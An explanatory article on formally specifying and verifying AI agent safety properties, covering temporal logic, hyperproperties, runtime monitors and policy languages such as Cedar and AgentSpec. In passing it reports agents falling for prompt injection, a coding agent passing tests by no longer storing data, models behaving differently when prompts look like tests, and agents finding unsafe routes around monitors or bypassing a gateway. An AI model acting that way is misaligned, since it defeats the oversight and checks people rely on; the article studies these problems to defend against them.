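# Formal specification of AI safety properties, and what carries over from protocol and hardware verification

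## What a formal specification says and what a proof against it shows

A formal specification states, in a logic or another language with exact meaning, which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that the system behaves only in those ways, with a computer checking the proof. Engineers have long used it on computer chips and communication protocols, and occasionally on software where a mistake would have serious consequences. AI safety researchers are interested in it because tests of an AI system cover only the situations that somebody thought to try, while a proof can cover all of them. But a proof always concerns a particular statement about a particular mathematical object, so its value depends on how that statement and object relate to what people are worried about.

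Take an AI agent that reads messages and pays bills under one rule: do not pay anyone unless the account holder has approved. Agents have already gone wrong in this way. Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, draws on real incidents in which AI agents made unauthorized purchases, leaked data, or fell for prompt injection, where an outsider plants instructions in text that the agent reads. Exact reasoning about the rule needs a fixed list of events:

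| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| read(source, text) | The agent reads a message with this text from this source |
| approve(p, r, a) | The account holder approves payment p, to recipient r, of amount a |
| pay(p, r, a) | The agent makes payment p, to recipient r, of amount a |
| stop | The account holder orders the agent to stop |
| halted | The agent has come to a halt |

A trace is the record of one run of a system, here a sequence of these events. In this one the agent behaves as it should:

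read(email, "Water bill, 40 pounds"), approve(1, water company, 40), pay(1, water company, 40)

Without the approval, the same payment breaks the rule. To turn the rule into a property, a condition that behaviours must meet, someone has to decide what counts as approval. In one version, every pay(p, r, a) in a trace must have an approve(p, r, a) somewhere before it, with the same payment, recipient and amount. Temporal logics can express this property, which we call φ, as a formula, but the English statement is enough for now.

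### Three inputs and two answers

Verification starts from a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and a property, φ. The environment is everything outside the system that can affect it. The question is whether

S ∥ E ⊨ φ

or in words, whether every trace that S can produce while running alongside E satisfies φ.

The designer has to decide what belongs in S and what belongs in E. For the payment agent, S might be only the small program between the language model and the bank that allows or refuses each payment order. E then includes the language model, treated as something that may order any payment at any moment, along with the people who send messages and the account holder, who may or may not approve. An E this permissive gives a strong result, because the proof holds whatever the messages contain and however badly the language model behaves. But some properties can't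 be proved unless E is restricted. If the other cars on a road may do anything, no self-driving car can avoid every collision, so the designer has to assume something about how people drive.

A verification tool returns either a proof that φ holds or a counterexample, which is a trace that violates φ. Suppose the payment agent's code checks the payment number and the recipient against the approval, but not the amount. This two-event trace shows the mistake: approve(1, water company, 40), pay(1, water company, 400). The tool can also run out of time or memory, which leaves open whether φ holds.

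In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) distinguishes four levels that are easily confused: properties, the specification, the implementation, and reality. For the payment agent, φ is a property. The specification is all the properties the designers choose, which might also include a requirement that the agent halt after a stop order. The implementation is the code. Reality includes a bank account, a water company, and a person who sometimes taps "approve" without reading. Hatfield-Dodds sees a substantial difficulty in the gap between each level and the next.

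### How the tools work

A model checker explores every state a model can reach. It begins at the starting state, lists every state one event away, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. If it finds a violation, the path to it is the counterexample. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis in France, founded the field in 1981. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) describes the method as an algorithm for determining whether an abstract model of a design satisfies a temporal formula. The method needs no human guidance, but it requires a finite number of states, or a finite simplification of an infinite system. A finite number can still be too many to explore. If each bill is new, approved or paid, ten bills give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Clarke, in a talk also called *Model Checking*, describes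 27 years of work on this "state explosion". One remedy is to leave out detail, for instance by recording whether an amount matches the approved one instead of the amount itself.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver looks for values that make a formula true. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, by Barrett and Tinelli, defines the problem as whether a first-order formula is satisfiable with respect to some logical theory, such as the arithmetic of whole numbers. To prove that a program's check guarantees a property, the user asks the solver for a case where the check passes and the property fails. Suppose an agent pays amount a whenever the approved amount b is at least as large, but the property requires a = b. The solver looks for values that satisfy both b ≥ a and a ≠ b, and finds a bug with b = 40 and a = 39. If the programmer changes the check to b = a, the solver finds that no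 such values exist, which proves the property. In many solvers, one component treats each comparison as a yes-or-no term and picks a combination of answers, and another tests whether any numbers fit that combination. Model checkers often use SMT solvers, so the two families of tools overlap. De Moura, who created both the solver Z3 and the proof assistant Lean, warns in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that proofs resting on such solvers often break when the solver is updated or when a developer rewords a specification without changing its meaning.

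With a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, a person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The proof can cover infinitely many cases through induction. Suppose the payment program keeps a list of approvals. The claim to prove is that, after any number of events, every entry on the list matches an earlier approve event and every payment so far had its approval. Both parts hold at the start, because the list is empty and there are no payments. A read event changes neither. An approve event adds an entry that matches it. A pay event occurs only if the matching entry is already on the list, so the approval came earlier. So if the claim holds after n events, it also holds after n + 1, and by induction it holds for traces of every length. Real proofs are far longer. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that, as of 2009,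 proving 8,700 lines of C code correct in seL4, an operating-system kernel, had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

A tester, by contrast, runs the system on some inputs and checks the results. This can be done in sophisticated ways. Hypothesis, a library that Hatfield-Dodds maintains, takes a property and searches at random for inputs that break it, with no full specification needed. Still, a thousand correct payments do not show that the next one will be correct, whereas the induction above covers every payment. The difference matters more when an AI's goal in writing code is to pass the tests. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests.

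A specification can easily be gamed, even though De Moura's conclusion that "a proof cannot be gamed" is fair as a claim about proofs. For example, an agent that never pays anybody satisfies φ. Similarly, a proof about the fast database would have stopped the trick only if somebody had specified that a database must store data.

### What a proof closes and what it leaves open

The specification-implementation gap is the difference between what the specification requires and what the system does. The forgotten amount check, which turned an approval for 40 pounds into a payment of 400, is an example. A proof closes this gap if S is the actual code rather than a simplified version of it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an engineer at Anthropic who used a couple of short prompts to have an AI model formalize one of the company's software packages, which produced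 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this encouraging for finding bugs, but say it doesn't settle whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification.

The world-specification gap is the difference between the specification and what people wanted or what the world is like. A proof does not close it. In the trace approve(1, water company, 40), pay(1, water company, 40), pay(1, water company, 40), both payments have a matching approval before them, so φ holds, but the account holder has paid the water bill twice. Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal to prove AI systems safe relative to a mathematical model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds makes the related complaint that somebody must still show that the model fits the world.

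Mathematics has the same trouble, even though its statements are already exact. The blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An error that makes a statement false comes to light when every attempt to prove it fails, but an error that makes a statement too weak doesn't show up this way. Of 290 AI-produced results that OpenAI published with Lean code in the autumn of 2026, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so. Reading the statement can also be a large job. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups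 rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part that defines the 26 "sporadic" groups.

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. It includes the specification, the models beneath it and the proof checker, and usually also the compiler and the runtime, the support code that every program in the language relies on. In one case, an AI rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and proved that, for any data under a gigabyte and at any compression level, compressing and then decompressing gives back the original. A program that merely copied its input would also satisfy that theorem, so the theorem cannot be the whole specification. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another AI agent then fuzzed the result,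 feeding it huge numbers of malformed inputs. Over 105 million runs turned up no memory errors in the proved code, but they exposed a crash in the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything, and a memory error in Lean's own runtime. The runtime adds 24 to a requested size, and for sizes near 2⁶⁴ the sum wraps round to a tiny number, so a very large read can go into a buffer of about 23 bytes. A malicious file of 156 bytes could trigger this error even though the proof was sound.

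The checker can also fail. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple number sequence, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check in the kernel. A second, independently written checker, nanoda, also accepted the disproof because the week-old version in use had an unrelated bug.

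Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and compares the arrangement to towing a spare car that breaks down too. De Moura's account, published two days later, gives some evidence that independent checkers help. A search with an AI specialized in cybersecurity found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the checker nanoda caught all of them. Because people were deliberately looking for these bugs, the result is not quite a counterexample to Paulson's claim, but it does suggest that an up-to-date second checker is worth running.

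The trusted base also grows when users take shortcuts. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which adds the compiler to the base. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a string function that returned an empty string by Lean's logical definition but the entire original string in compiled code. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. A user who checked Lean's list of the proof's axioms would have seen the extra assumption.

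People can shrink the trusted base but not eliminate it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a new checker with a machine-checked proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, if the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Bugs in the compiler and runtime remain possible, so De Moura's colleagues also produced a version in another programming language, where the same bugs are unlikely to recur. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who created the checker, recounts that mathematicians turned to it when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

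Finally, influence or information can pass through a side channel, a route that the formal model leaves out. De Moura gives the example of an AI that rewrites a library for encrypted web connections and leaves in a branch that depends on the secret key. Every output is correct, but the running time varies with the key, so an attacker who measures it can learn something about the key. Ruling this out requires a proof that covers timing as well as outputs. Similarly, if the payment agent pays approved bills at once when the account is full and waits when it is low, the water company can guess at the balance from the delay, even though every trace satisfies φ. The list of events doesn't record times. Adding them would bring the delay into the model, but would still leave out heat, power use and any other side channel nobody thought to include.

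These distinctions matter more in 2026 because proofs have become easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Kleppmann had expected that once AI could write the proofs, the hard part would be defining the specification, and Tolmach and Klaus find that this is now the bottleneck.

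## Kinds of property a specification can state

The payment rule φ forbids payments without prior approval. Other rules for AI agents require something to happen, require two runs to match, or limit a probability. The kind of property determines which proof methods apply, whether a test can ever reveal a violation, and whether a program monitoring the agent can prevent one.

### Safety and liveness

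Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as a trace, which is an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, they repeat its last state forever. A property P is a set of traces, and a system satisfies P if every trace it can produce is in P.

P is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Writing σ[..i] for the first i states of a trace σ:

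if σ ∉ P, there is an i such that, for every infinite continuation β, σ[..i]β ∉ P

The payment rule fits this definition. Once pay(1, water company, 40) occurs without prior approval, the run has broken the rule, and a later approval doesn't change that.

P is a liveness property if no finite beginning is ever beyond repair:

for every finite trace α, there is an infinite continuation β such that αβ ∈ P

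"After a stop order, the agent eventually halts" is a liveness property. An agent still working an hour or even a year after the order might yet halt, so watching it run can never reveal a violation. A model checker can still find one if the system has finitely many states, because a run that never halts must revisit some state, and the tool can report the loop.

"After a stop order, the agent halts within five seconds" is a safety property if the trace records times, because a finite trace can show that the agent was still running after five seconds. Whoever writes the requirement usually wants a time limit, since an agent that halts much later is no use to the person who gave the order. Somebody then has to choose the limit and defend it.

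*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives a similar pair of properties for agents in general. The safety property is "never hold two conflicting commitments at once", and the liveness property is "eventually respond to every high-priority request".

"Safety" in this sense is much narrower than in ordinary speech. Participants in the University of Pennsylvania workshop that produced *Science of Safe AI* (2025) had no single definition of the word and applied it to system states, resistance to attackers and effects on people. Usage varies even among specialists. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) applies "safety property" to any temporal-logic formula about an agent's plan, which it defines as a finite list of actions. A finite plan visibly violates "eventually halts" if it ends without a halt, but an agent that runs indefinitely has no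 last action at which to check.

Proofs of safety usually use induction, as in the proof for the payment program. To prove liveness, the prover looks for a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Suppose the agent has k unfinished jobs when the stop order arrives, accepts no new ones, and finishes or abandons one job at each step. Then it halts after at most k steps. If the agent can still accept jobs after the order, the number of unfinished jobs may never reach zero and the argument fails, so the designer knows to examine how the agent accepts jobs.

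Many requirements belong to neither class, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given any P, let P̄ contain every trace whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in P. P̄ is a safety property because it excludes a trace only when some finite beginning of that trace has no continuation in P. Let L contain every trace that is in P or outside P̄. A trace in both P̄ and L must be in P, so P̄ ∩ L = P. L is a liveness property because every finite trace α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α is in P, it is also in L. If none is, every continuation of α is outside P̄ and therefore in L. A prover can therefore split any requirement about single runs into a safety part and a liveness part, and use the appropriate method on each.

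### Writing properties in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for properties of traces. It combines ordinary "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→) with operators about time:

| Formula | Name | When it holds at a given position in a trace |
|---|---|---|
| X a | next | a holds at the next position |
| F a | eventually | a holds now or at some later position |
| G a | always | a holds now and at every later position |
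| a U b | until | b holds now or later, and a holds at every position before that |
| a W b | weak until | a U b holds, or a holds forever |

To keep the payment rule short, let p stand for a payment together with its recipient and amount. The rule is then, for each payment p:

¬pay(p) W approve(p)

In words, the agent does not make payment p until the account holder approves p, and if the approval never comes, the agent never pays p. The ordinary "until", ¬pay(p) U approve(p), would be wrong here because it also requires the account holder to approve every payment eventually, including fraudulent ones. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a property that combines safety and liveness. Weak until keeps the safety part, which rules out the wrong order of events, and drops the liveness part, which requires the awaited event to happen.

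The p matters too. It is tempting to write simply ¬pay W approve, "no paying until there has been an approval". Consider this trace:

approve(1, water company, 40), pay(1, water company, 40), pay(2, stranger, 900)

The first event is an approval, so the formula already holds and places no condition on later events. The agent can then pay strangers indefinitely without violating it. If each payment has its own formula, approving payment 1 does not satisfy the formula for payment 2.

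The correct formula still allows the agent to pay the water bill twice on one approval. Adding the property G(pay(p) → X G ¬pay(p)), or "after payment p, never payment p again", rules this out. The requirement about stopping becomes G(stop → F halted). Plain LTL has no clock, but timed versions attach an interval to the operator, as in G(stop → F[0,5] halted) for a five-second limit.

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) gives 30 temporal properties for systems in which one agent divides up a user's request and passes the parts to other agents and tools. One example has the same form as the payment rule: a transaction agent must not invest before a planning agent has calculated the risk. The formulas are in CTL, a branching-time logic whose operators also refer to alternative futures. AG means "in every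 state the system can reach", AF means "eventually, on every possible future", and EF means "eventually, on at least one possible future".

Small differences in these operators are easy to miss. Allegrini and colleagues describe one property in English as the system always being able to reach a state where the main agent replies to the user, but they write it as EF(reply). Read from the starting state, EF(reply) requires only that at least one run reaches a reply, so a system that replies on one run and gets stuck on all the others would satisfy it. The correct formula for the English description is AG EF(reply), which requires a reply to remain possible from every state the system can reach.

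### Properties that compare runs

Some properties cannot be judged from a single run. Suppose the payment agent must not reveal the account balance to the companies it deals with. In one run the balance is 10,000 pounds, and the agent tells the water company that it will pay on Tuesday. In another the balance is 12 pounds, and it says Friday. Each message is harmless alone, but the difference between them leaks information about the balance.

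Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave such conditions a general form. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if each of its traces is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the whole set of traces that it can produce is one of the permitted sets. Their main example is non-interference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider observes. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) puts a common version in terms of "low" events, those that outsiders can see: any two traces with the same low inputs must have the same low outputs. With T for the system's set of traces:

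for all t, t′ in T: if lowin(t) = lowin(t′), then lowout(t) = lowout(t′)

One way to check this rule is to run two copies of the system side by side and treat the pair as one larger system. "The copies never give different low outputs after the same low inputs" is then an ordinary safety property of the pair, and existing tools can look for a violation. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, a talk abstract by Schneider, describes extending this method, called self-composition, to a larger class of hyperproperties. The drawback is that the pair has many more states than one copy. Two copies of a system with ten bills have as many states as a single system with twenty.

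A hyperproperty that holds for a design may also fail once a programmer turns the design into code. If a design satisfies a trace property, so does any program whose behaviours are a subset of those the design allows. Clarkson and Schneider show that this is not true of hyperproperties in general. For example, a design may allow a system to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the design satisfies the policy that possible outputs do not depend on secrets. A program that always outputs the secret bit does only what the design allows, but it reveals the secret. The stricter rule above, which requires identical outputs for identical low inputs, still holds in any program whose behaviours are a subset of the design's.

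But the strict rule doesn't suit a language model that picks its words partly at random, because two runs can differ by chance with no secret involved. Requiring only that the same outputs be *possible* is too weak, since an agent could pass while revealing the balance 99 times in a hundred and naming a random figure the other time. The natural fix is to compare probabilities. *PACE* (2026) describes a defence that checks an agent's tool calls. Its standard is that if two contexts differ only in a secret, no observer should be able to tell their outgoing data apart beyond a bound δ, but the defence itself falls short of this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a probabilistic non-interference theorem for agents written in a small programming language that tracks where data came from. The theorem is "termination-insensitive", so it does not cover what an observer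 could learn from whether the program finishes.

"The agent behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested" is another hyperproperty. Either refusing or answering a borderline request may be acceptable. The problem is an agent that refuses in the test but answers in real use, which nobody can detect from a single run.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, made the comparison experimentally. They wrote 20 tasks in two wordings each and presented each wording as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, and as a standalone request. Seven samples per prompt gave 840 answers for each model. The open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct refused 59% of the time under the evaluation framing, 55% under the live framing and 47.5% under the standalone framing. Only the difference between the evaluation and standalone framings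 was clearly more than chance. The model complied harmfully in 3.6% of answers under the evaluation framing and 7.1% under the live framing. Several other models were more cautious when the user seemed live, but this contrast between models largely disappeared when a different AI judge scored the answers. With only 20 tasks, the experiment is better evidence that the comparison is feasible than that any particular model's behavior differs consistently between framings.

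Burnat and Davidson say that they measured the effect of a framing, not a belief or an intention. A specification that mentions belief needs an atomic predicate for "believes it is being tested", meaning a basic yes-or-no term that the logic itself does not define. Researchers have tried to supply one with probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), however, a standard probe misclassified 94.5% of deployment prompts as tests once they had the layout of a benchmark question. Training on pairs that separated layout from context cut the error to 7.2%. So it is more practical to specify that behaviour must not depend on certain cues in the input, which a tester can add or remove.

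That still leaves cues nobody thought of. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points to a partial remedy, which is to give tests the same mix of tasks as real use. A task that makes the model suspect a test should then do so equally in both, and the test results remain a reasonable guide to real use.

### Probabilities and margins

A probabilistic property limits how likely something is to happen, for example "the chance of an unauthorized payment in a run is below one in a thousand". A single run can't confirm or refute it. If a designer can supply a model that gives the probability of every step, a probabilistic model checker can calculate whether the property holds. Suppose each bill the agent handles has a 0.0001 chance of leading to an unauthorized payment, independently of the others. Over ten bills, the chance of at least one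 unauthorized payment is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰, or just under 0.001, so the property holds. Over twenty bills it is about 0.002, so the property fails.

For a language model nobody knows these probabilities, so testers estimate them from samples. If the true error rate were 0.3%, a run of 1,000 clean trials would still occur about 5% of the time. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand needs about 3,000 trials without an error. That calculation assumes that real use resembles the trials, which is a poor assumption when an attacker chooses the inputs.

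A requirement on an average can be a trace property or a hyperproperty, depending on what is averaged. Clarkson and Schneider contrast "the mean response time in each run is under one second", a trace property, with "the mean response time over all runs is under one second", a hyperproperty. A system with a few very slow runs can fail the first and satisfy the second.

For robots and vehicles, a plain yes or no throws away useful information. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes quantities that vary over time, such as distance or speed, and gives each formula a robustness score as well as a truth value. For the condition "distance is more than 2 m", the score at any moment is the distance minus 2. "Always" takes the smallest score over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest. Suppose a robot measures its distance from a person as 5, 3 and 2.4 m:

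| Distance | Margin over 2 m |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 3 |
| 3 m | 1 |
| 2.4 m | 0.4 |

The score for "always more than 2 m" is the smallest margin, 0.4. A positive score means that the formula holds, and here it would still hold if every measurement were off by less than 0.4 m. A fourth reading of 1.7 m would lower the score to −0.3, which means the formula is violated. This score differs from the local robustness of a neural network, which concerns whether small changes to an input alter the output.

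A robot that stays at 2.4 m the whole time also gets a score of 0.4, because only the worst moment counts. The measurements also don't show how close the robot came between readings. When a formula combines a distance in metres with a speed in metres per second, which number is smaller depends on the units, so the designer has to rescale them first.

### What a monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a trace as it unfolds and blocks or reports violations. Monitors are attractive for AI agents because they need no proof about the language model. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor that can do nothing but halt the run can enforce only safety properties.

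The monitor has access to only one run, so it cannot enforce a condition that depends on other runs, which rules out hyperproperties. It has no access to future events, so it must halt a run that violates the policy now, even if later events would have corrected the violation. If it rejects a run, it does so after a finite number of steps. Any policy that fits these restrictions is therefore a safety property, meaning that every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.

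Schneider's simplest example is a monitor for the policy "send no messages after reading a file". The monitor starts in a state called "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read. From then on, it halts the program at any attempt to send a message. The same policy could stop an AI agent from reading a confidential document and then posting it online, but it would also block every harmless message after the read. A monitor cannot enforce non-interference itself, but it can enforce a cruder safety property that implies non-interference. To work, the monitor must intercept every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system. The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor.

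A monitor cannot enforce every safety property by halting the agent. For example, "Nobody waits more than five seconds for an answer" is a safety property, but halting the agent does not produce an answer, and the monitor cannot prevent time from passing. A monitor that can shut the agent down can enforce "The agent halts within five seconds of a stop order" by doing so just before the deadline. This also guarantees that the agent eventually halts after a stop order, which is a liveness property. A designer can therefore sometimes secure a liveness property by enforcing a stricter safety property that implies it.

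Five years later, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that a monitor can enforce more properties if it can edit the run by holding back actions and inserting others. Suppose each payment must be followed directly by a ledger entry. A halting monitor cannot guarantee this, because once it lets a payment through, the agent may stop before writing the entry. An editing monitor can hold the payment while the agent continues as if it had gone through, then release the payment and the entry together once the agent writes the entry, much as a database handles a transaction. Editing monitors can enforce any reasonable property for which an infinite run is valid exactly when it passes through infinitely many valid stopping points.

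This result does not contradict Schneider's theorem, which concerns weaker monitors, but its practical value depends on whether the monitor can hold an action back. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email, where a monitor can't pretend to send it, wait for the reply, and then decide that it should not have been sent. Many of the actions people worry about with AI agents also can't be held back until their results are known. For example, if the agent needs the bank's confirmation number for its ledger entry, the monitor has to release the payment first.

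Language-model agents present another difficulty. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and judged monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding rests on a single study, but it fits the theory, in which blocking a bad action enforces a property of that action, while a safe outcome for the whole task is a separate property that must also be specified.

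### Vacuous truth

Safety properties are easiest to satisfy by doing nothing. Lamport illustrates this in *Session 9 Liveness* with mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time. An algorithm that never lets any process use the resource satisfies this requirement, just as an agent that never pays anyone satisfies the payment rule.

A related problem is vacuous truth. G(stop → F halted) is true of any trace in which no stop event occurs, because a claim about every stop order holds automatically when there are none. Suppose the stop button does nothing because a programmer connected it to an event named "halt_request", while the specification refers to "stop". The tool will still report that the property holds.

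Contradictory assumptions are worse. Suppose the environment model E requires the account holder to approve every bill within a day and never to approve a bill above 100 pounds. If the model includes a bill for 120 pounds, no trace can meet both assumptions. A system with no traces satisfies every property, including "the agent always pays" and "the agent never pays".

A designer can catch many of these mistakes by asking the tool to prove something that ought to be false. If it can prove G ¬stop, which means that a stop order never occurs, something is wrong with the model. To rule out the agent that never pays, the designer can add a liveness property such as G(approve(p) → F pay(p)), which requires every approved payment to go through eventually. This conflicts with the stop order, because a halted agent can't pay, so the better version is G(approve(p) → F(pay(p) ∨ halted)), where ∨ means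 "or". Dantas and colleagues use a corresponding measure in experiments, the "safe success rate", which counts only tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the rule, so an agent that does nothing scores zero.

The following table sorts some common demands on AI systems by class, with the methods that could check or enforce each one.

| Demand | Class | What could check or enforce it |
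|---|---|---|
| No payment without the account holder's approval | Safety | Proof by induction, a model checker, or a monitor that blocks the payment |
| After a stop order, the agent eventually halts | Liveness | Proof with a decreasing quantity, or a model checker that looks for endless loops; watching a run cannot reveal a violation |
| After a stop order, the agent halts within five seconds | Safety, with times in the trace | A timed model checker, or a monitor that can shut the agent down |
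| Each payment has a ledger entry directly after it | Safety and liveness combined | Proof of both halves, or an editing monitor if it can hold the payment back |
| The account balance does not affect what outsiders see | Hyperproperty | Proof about pairs of runs, or a programming language that tracks the flow of information |
| The agent behaves the same whether or not a prompt looks like a test | Hyperproperty, usually probabilistic | Repeated samples with and without chosen cues, which give evidence but no proof |
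| Fewer than one run in a thousand contains an unauthorized payment | Probabilistic | A probabilistic model checker if the probabilities are known, otherwise sampling |
| The robot stays more than 2 m from people | Safety, with an STL robustness score | Proof from a model of the robot's motion, or a monitor with reliable distance sensors |
| The agent never deceives or harms anyone | None until somebody defines "deceives" and "harms" | Depends on the definitions |

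## Languages for specifying what an AI agent may do

An AI agent acts on the world through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, such as pay(1, water company, 40). A program between the agent and its tools can check each call against written rules. The languages for writing these rules differ in what a rule can refer to: the call itself, earlier calls, where the call's data came from, or the meaning of a text.

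### Authorization languages

Companies already use authorization languages to decide which users may open which files, and an agent can be treated as one more user. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe a language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) built for this purpose. A Cedar request names a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context, which holds any other details. Each policy either permits or forbids some requests. The payment rule needs two:

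```
permit(principal == Agent::"bill-payer", action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.approved &&
       resource.recipient == context.recipient &&
       resource.amount == context.amount };

forbid(principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.paid };
```

The resource is a record of one payment, which a separate program fills in when the account holder approves the payment. Suppose the record for payment 1 shows an approved payment of 40 pounds to the water company, not yet made, and the agent tries to pay 400. The checking program sends Cedar a request with the bill-payer as principal, "pay" as action, payment 1 as resource, and the water company and 400 as context. Cedar selects the policies that could apply to this principal and resource, in this case both. The approval exists and the recipients match, but the amounts differ, so the permit policy's condition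 is false. The forbid policy's condition is also false, because nobody has paid the bill yet. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy and no forbid policy holds, so it denies this one.

An order for 40 pounds would go through. The separate program would then set "paid" to true. If the agent ordered the same payment again, both policies would apply, and the forbid policy would take precedence.

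The original rule required approval before payment, but the Cedar version doesn't specify which comes first. Cedar doesn't store earlier requests, so another program, which is part of the trusted base, has to turn the history into the attributes "approved" and "paid". If two orders for payment 1 arrive before that program updates the record, Cedar allows both. Cedar also can't require an action, such as halting after a stop order, because it only allows or denies requests.

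Cutler and colleagues modeled Cedar in Lean and proved that it denies every request that no policy permits, and that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy. The proofs exposed several bugs in the design. Customers run a separate program written in Rust. Its developers check that it agrees with the Lean model by testing both on large numbers of random inputs, not by proof.

Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error. This is harmless for a permit policy, but if somebody misspells "paid" in the forbid policy, that policy no longer blocks anything. Cedar's validator catches such errors by checking policies against a list of the attributes that each type of record has.

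Cedar is deliberately limited, with no general loops, so that an SMT solver can check a policy against every possible request. If a developer deleted the line about amounts, the solver could compare the old and new policies and return a request that only the new one allows, such as the order for 400 pounds. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, these checks took 75 milliseconds on average.

Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, is based on the logic-programming language Datalog. In the same tests, which Cedar's own developers ran on three example applications, Cedar reached decisions 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. The developers also write that no earlier authorization language had an exact translation for solvers that always gave an answer. A Rego user can therefore check individual requests but can't count on an automatic answer about all possible requests.

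AWS now sells Cedar as a control on agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts agents' calls to tools and checks each one against Cedar policies. The gateway blocks all calls by default, and AWS argues that the language model cannot get around a check that runs outside the agent. This is true only of calls that pass through the gateway, and an agent that can run its own code with a network connection may be able to bypass it.

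### Rule languages made for agents

AgentSpec is a rule language for agents built on language models. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a list of conditions to check, and a response. Their example asks the user to confirm any transfer to somebody outside the family. The payment rule would look like this:

```
rule @approved_payments_only
trigger pay
check !has_unused_approval
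enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A rule can stop the agent, prompt the user, return the decision to the language model for review, or trigger a different action. In the driving version, for example, a rule can increase the following distance.

Somebody has to write the condition has_unused_approval as a Python function. The function can examine the agent's whole history, so it can express "before" directly. But it now contains almost all of the payment rule, and no tool can decide in general whether two Python functions always agree. AgentSpec therefore can't offer the automatic analysis that Cedar's limits make possible. AgentSpec also allows any action that no rule catches, while Cedar denies any action that no policy permits. If a developer adds a tool and forgets to write a rule for it, an AgentSpec agent can use it freely and a Cedar agent can't use it.

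Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on 750 risky programming requests. Their results add up to 422 cases in which the agent tried to run code, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 programs that went through, 58 were in two categories where inspection found that the code lacked the expected flaw. Another 22 were in the side-channel category, where the rules caught only 3 of 25 programs. Human reviewers let 58 of the flagged programs through as harmless. Each check took about 3 milliseconds, compared with 25 seconds for an average run of the agent.

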